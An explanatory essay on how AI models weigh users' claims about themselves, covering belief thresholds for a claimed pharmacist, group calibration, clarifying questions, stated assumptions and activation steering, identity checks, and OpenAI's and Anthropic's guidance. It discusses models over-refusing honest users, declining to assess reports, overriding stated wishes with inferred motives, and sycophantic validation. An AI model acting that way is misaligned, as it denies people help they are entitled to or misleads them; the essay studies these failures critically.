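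A user says he is a pharmacist and asks what dose of a drug would be fatal. The model estimates an 80% chance that he is telling the truth, but wrongly believing him would do nine times as much harm as wrongly doubting him. The model should answer only if the chance is above 90%, so it should withhold the dose. If each wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, answering 100 such users would do 180 units of harm, and refusing them all would do 80.

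The model refuses the 80 real pharmacists even though it estimates that each is probably honest. It should therefore say "I can't give this out without knowing who is asking" rather than "I don't believe you're a pharmacist," which would misstate that estimate.

Most self-reports are far from such a threshold. The school librarian's report of sore knees and a broken lift is very likely true, and an unnecessary letter would do little harm.

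### Disputed costs and misleading averages

The rule gives a definite answer only once someone has decided how much worse one error is than the other. People disagree about that, and no experiment can establish how to weigh a poisoning against inconvenience to pharmacists. If wrongly believing the pharmacist is three times as bad as wrongly doubting him, instead of nine, the threshold falls to 75% and the model should answer. One could argue for the lower figure because a determined person can find the dose elsewhere, or for the higher one because the harm is irreversible.

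Developers decide how much weight to give the harm from wrongly believing users and the harm from wrongly doubting them, but the two don't affect developers equally. A poisoning could lead to a lawsuit, while a pharmacist who gets no answer will probably look it up elsewhere, so a developer has a motive to exaggerate the risk of believing users. With flattering replies, a developer has a motive to understate that risk, because users like them and any harm is hard to trace.

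A model can also be accurate on average and still treat a group unfairly. Suppose 1,000 users claim to be pharmacists, the model gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, and 800 of the claims are true. Overall, its estimates are perfectly calibrated. Of these users, 900 write like native speakers of English, and 702 of them (78%) are pharmacists. The other 100 write like people who learned English later, and 98 of them (98%) are pharmacists. If the model answers only when it estimates at least a 90% chance that the claim is true, it refuses everyone, though it should have answered the second group.

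Giving each group its own probability would be a risky way to fix this problem. It would justify doubting honest members of any group whose claims are less often true, because of what other people did. Impostors could also learn to write like the trusted group. The model would do better to look for evidence about the particular claim, such as whether the question contains details that only a pharmacist would know. Developers still need the figures for each group, since the problem doesn't show up in the average.

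### Clarifying questions

The model can often ask before it chooses. A question that would settle the matter is worth asking when its burden on the user, Q, is less than the expected loss from the model's best guess, which is the smaller of (1 − p) × B and p × D.

For the librarian, that figure is tiny, so a question would mostly delay her letter. For the man with chest pain it is 0.7, but waiting for his reply could be dangerous, so the model should tell him to call an ambulance and ask its questions afterwards. For the pharmacist it is 0.8, but asking "Are you really a pharmacist?" would help little, because an impostor will also answer yes. Questions help much more when people have been unclear or left something out than when they have a motive to lie.

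There is little direct evidence that asking users questions reduces discounting. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that asking people for their preferences works particularly well when a system can't reliably infer them. It also reports that people often struggle to explain their needs or motives even when asked. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, some participants mentioned further symptoms because the model asked. A better test would randomly assign users to the same model with or without an opening question, then compare how well the advice fits each user.

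Clarifying questions take effort to answer, and some users would have to answer more of them than others. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested were more likely to label a message too vague when it was in Hindi typed in Latin letters. If a model asked a question every time it applied that label, people who type Hindi this way would have to answer more questions to get the same help. Developers should therefore prefer questions whose answers would change the advice. In Wong's headache experiment, one such question would have been which country the user was in.

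### Conditional answers

When a model doesn't know the facts, it can also give advice for each possibility: "If the headache came on suddenly, go to the emergency room now. If it has built up over weeks, call your doctor today." The user gets help immediately, and the model doesn't have to guess which description fits.

OpenAI encourages something similar in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that faces an ambiguous question should address each possible meaning if it can.

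Conditional answers are longer, and users have to pick the part that applies to them. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct medical conditions from a model's suggestions. They would presumably find it easier to say whether a headache started suddenly than whether it came from a bleed. Each "if" in an answer should therefore refer to something users can observe.

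Making an answer conditional on a self-report fails for dangerous information, because "if you are a pharmacist, the fatal dose is..." gives everyone the dose. It also suits some self-reports badly. A model that writes "if your knees really do hurt" needlessly casts doubt on something only the user can feel.

### Having the model state its assumptions

Sometimes a model responds badly because it has misjudged what the person wants. To elicit a model's assumptions about the user, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, showed models a user's message and asked for the three most likely descriptions of the person who wrote it, with a probability for each. When someone wrote about feeling left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, a Llama model's first guess, at 50%, was "Hurt and Seeking Validation". Across messages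 about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses.

The researchers also had models score messages from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or that the user is right. Models that scored the wish for emotional support higher tended to validate the user more in their replies (correlation 0.62).

To test whether the assumptions influence the replies, they trained a probe for each assumption on two Llama models. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of the probe's weights, v, to its internal numbers, h:

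h_steered = h + α × v

When the researchers used a negative α to weaken assumptions such as "the user wants validation", the replies became less validating. Another model's quality scores for the replies fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered directly against sycophancy. Steering had little effect on factual errors, which is unsurprising because a better guess about what someone wants doesn't supply missing knowledge.

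Cheng and colleagues also asked people what kind of support they would expect from an AI if they asked it a question, and asked others what the writer of the same question was seeking from another person. For questions phrased to invite reassurance, 94% chose comfort or encouragement when the listener was human and 58% when it was an AI. Models therefore seem to overestimate how often users want comfort. But part of the gap could come from asking one group what they would expect and the other what the writer was seeking, because people may expect facts from an AI and still want comfort. A further test, in which annotators judged the intent behind messages addressed to an AI or to no one in particular, pointed in the same direction as the first comparison. Even so, 58% is a majority, so a model that gave everyone only information would let down many of the people who wrote those questions.

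Steering requires no effort from users, but it applies the developer's guess to everyone. If a model instead states its assumption in the reply, such as "I'm assuming you want a plan rather than sympathy," the user can correct it in a few words. Cheng and colleagues suggest a dashboard where users could see and change such assumptions, but they haven't tested one. They found that asking a model to state its assumptions first can make its replies more sycophantic, perhaps because a model that has just written that someone wants reassurance is more likely to give it.

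A model's stated assumptions may also be a poor guide to what it will do. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the procedure on 300 requests for advice, using an original model and retrained versions of it. In one retrained version, labelled antisocial, assuming that users want emotional support was no longer correlated with validating them (−0.02). A user of that version could correct the displayed assumption and still get the same reply. Developers would need to check that corrections change the advice before asking users to make them.

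### Preferences that users set

Users could instead say in advance how they want a model to treat them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three roles. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. The model would have to give a brief reason whenever it pushed back, and the user could overrule it.

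This mode would help with conflicting complaints. Anderson and colleagues note that users have objected when ChatGPT was too affirming and objected again when it turned cold. No single default will please both groups. But they only argue for such a mode and did not test whether people choose well or get better advice with it.

People might pick a role on a good day and need a different one on a bad day. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned lost sleep and mounting distress, yet the chatbot stayed as enthusiastic as before. A model that stuck to the chosen role in such a case would be discounting what the user is saying now in favour of a choice made weeks ago. What someone says in the conversation should normally count for more than the setting. Users also have to find and understand settings, so many will only ever see the default.

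Zhao and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Because people find it hard to state their needs, the researchers' system infers motives from what people do. It collects observations, groups those that seem to share a motive or conflict with one another, and repeats the process on the resulting interpretations. In one example, Amy uses a particular program to write papers, and a deep enough interpretation would be that the program "reinforces her identity as a 'serious' academic".

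In one evaluation, raters scored these interpretations and those of an earlier system on a scale from −3 to 3. The new interpretations scored much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Twelve people then let the system monitor their computer use for at least four days and rated the actions it proposed. They judged these actions better at meeting their underlying needs and just as useful for the immediate task.

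That is better evidence than anyone has for the three roles, though it comes from only 12 volunteers. The method could also lead a system to discount what users say. If Amy says that she uses the program because her co-authors do, the system already has another explanation that makes it seem more insightful, and she can't easily disprove a claim about her hidden motives. It is safer for the system to present such inferences as suggestions. For example, it could offer to protect some time for writing, and drop the idea if Amy declines.

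### Identity checks and appeals

Some claims are worth checking because outsiders can verify them and people have reasons to misstate them. Consider again the 100 users who say they are pharmacists, of whom 80 are. Suppose a licence check passes 95% of real pharmacists and 5% of impostors. Then 76 pharmacists and one impostor pass, so about 99% of those who pass are genuine, which is above the 90% threshold. If everyone agrees to take the check, the model wrongly turns away 4 pharmacists instead of 80.

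Some people would rather leave than send documents to a company, as with ChatGPT's age checks. Honest users have to prove what they have already truthfully said, and the developer has to pay for the check and protect the data. Requiring proof might be reasonable when a user asks about a fatal dose, but it would be absurd when they want help with a letter about a broken lift.

The four pharmacists who fail the check need a way to appeal. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users should be able in practice to inspect, question and contest the basis of an AI system's output, and that an explanation alone isn't enough. They also want systems to tell users what to do about a limitation. By that standard, "I can't verify your licence" is a poor reply unless the model also tells the pharmacist where to get the information or have the check reviewed. Their framework sets out what users are owed but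 doesn't include a validated way to measure whether a system provides it.

People also can't appeal unless they know that the system discounted what they said, so a developer who relies on appeals will miss cases like the librarian's.

### Modesty about the model's own view

Clinical ethicists advise hospital staff on morally difficult treatment decisions. Weidmann-Hügle and Monteverde (2022), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Chronic Illness*, argue that their profession developed around emergencies and serves people with long illnesses badly. In a crisis, the main questions are what the patient wants and whether she can consent. Someone who has had multiple sclerosis for years also knows how she manages her symptoms, what she has given up, and how the illness has changed what she values. Case reports tend to leave this knowledge out, and may describe her only by her initials. Patients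 also learn to tell their own stories in medical terms, which the sociologist Arthur Frank calls "narrative surrender".

Weidmann-Hügle and Monteverde recommend that ethicists practice epistemic modesty by treating such patients as "lay experts" on their own conditions and making room for the parts of their experience that medical language leaves out. Before giving standard advice to a user with a chronic illness, a chatbot following this recommendation would ask what has worked for her. It would also keep her own description of the problem in its reply.

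Their case is theoretical and relies partly on their own experience as ethicists. They say they know of no studies of this problem in ethics consultation. Still, modesty has an advantage over identity checks and settings because most of the effort falls on the listener. That effort takes time, which a chatbot has plenty of and hospitals often lack.

Modesty can also be a mistake, as it was when models in the urn game declined to assess reporters they had little information about. A model should be modest about its own guesses, which gives it more reason to use what people tell it about themselves.

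### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that more capable models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions. This could help the librarian, whose intention is plain. It could also make discounting worse, since a model that is good at guessing what people want may act on its guess instead of what they said.

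OpenAI addresses that danger in the new Spec, warning in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it and help them think it over. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, GPT-5.4 responded well to the request for a designer bag in Lee's experiment.

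In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already gave avoiding paternalism as a reason to make as many default behaviours as possible easy for users to override, even without an explicit instruction. Both versions limit users' control. In the new one, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

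The section on context in OpenAI's revised Model Spec matters most for self-reports. According to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to distinguish what users have said from what the models have inferred. A model shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. Preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask.

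KIberblick also reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Wohn and colleagues interviewed someone who had this worry and advised asking every question twice, with and without mentioning autism.

In one of OpenAI's examples of an unverified claim, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically finds that the bank details have changed, and should check with the user before paying. This fits the decision rule, because the new details are probably genuine, but wrongly believing them could send the money to a thief, and asking takes only a minute. The case is also easy, since the user can find out the answer and has no reason to lie about it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers this obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. The pharmacist would be a better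 example because the considerations do conflict in that case.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the revision has widened the difference. Outsiders can test whether a model obeys a rule against letting inferred preferences override instructions, but no list of rules will cover everything people say about themselves. A model with good judgement might handle the remaining cases better, but its failures are harder to define in advance.

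Anthropic's system prompts are more concrete about whom to believe. Under the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Claude normally treats users as capable adults but may be somewhat paternalistic when someone has mentioned distress and a mistake could be fatal. The angry email is a milder case, so OpenAI's refusal to let a model decide for the user there doesn't show that the companies would disagree about a person at risk of suicide.

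OpenAI itself says, in a line that KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Measuring both errors

OpenAI tests how well its models comply with the Spec and reports overall scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. A single score helps track progress, but it can't show whether a model believes people too readily or too reluctantly.

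Suppose researchers give two models the same 1,000 reports, of which 900 are true:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports wrongly doubted, out of 900 | 10 | 90 |
| False reports wrongly believed, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Total cost if doubting costs nine times as much | 180 | 820 |
| Total cost if believing costs nine times as much | 820 | 180 |

Model A would be far better for people reporting chest pain, and Model B for requests about fatal doses, even though the two are equally accurate overall. Because accuracy alone hides this difference, developers should publish the share of true reports that a model wrongly doubts and the share of false reports that it wrongly believes, preferably for each kind of report.

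Researchers should also count the reports that a model declines to assess. Suppose a hypothetical Model C declines to assess 200 of the 900 true reports, wrongly rejects 7 of the other 700, and wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 false ones. Model C is 98% accurate if researchers drop the declined reports, but it fails to use 207 of the 900 true reports, or 23%. In the urn game, dropping such cases made one model appear to trust Black reporters more than white ones.

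Both error rates need to be measured separately for each group, which takes large samples. If a model wrongly doubts 13% of true reports from one group and 10% from another, researchers need about 1,800 true reports from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers who write the messages themselves can produce as many as they need.

A model could reach equal error rates across groups by making one group work harder, for instance by asking its members twice as many questions or demanding proof from them more often. Evaluators should count those demands, and they should score what the model does as well as what it says.

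Even then, tests on invented users can miss failures that matter to real ones. Anderson and colleagues want developers to measure what happens after a conversation ends, including whether people regret acting on the advice. For self-reports, a developer could ask a sample of users a week later whether the model had understood their situation and whether what they told it turned out to be right. The answers would be imperfect and many people wouldn't reply, but the librarian could report that she had asked for a letter and was still using the stairs.
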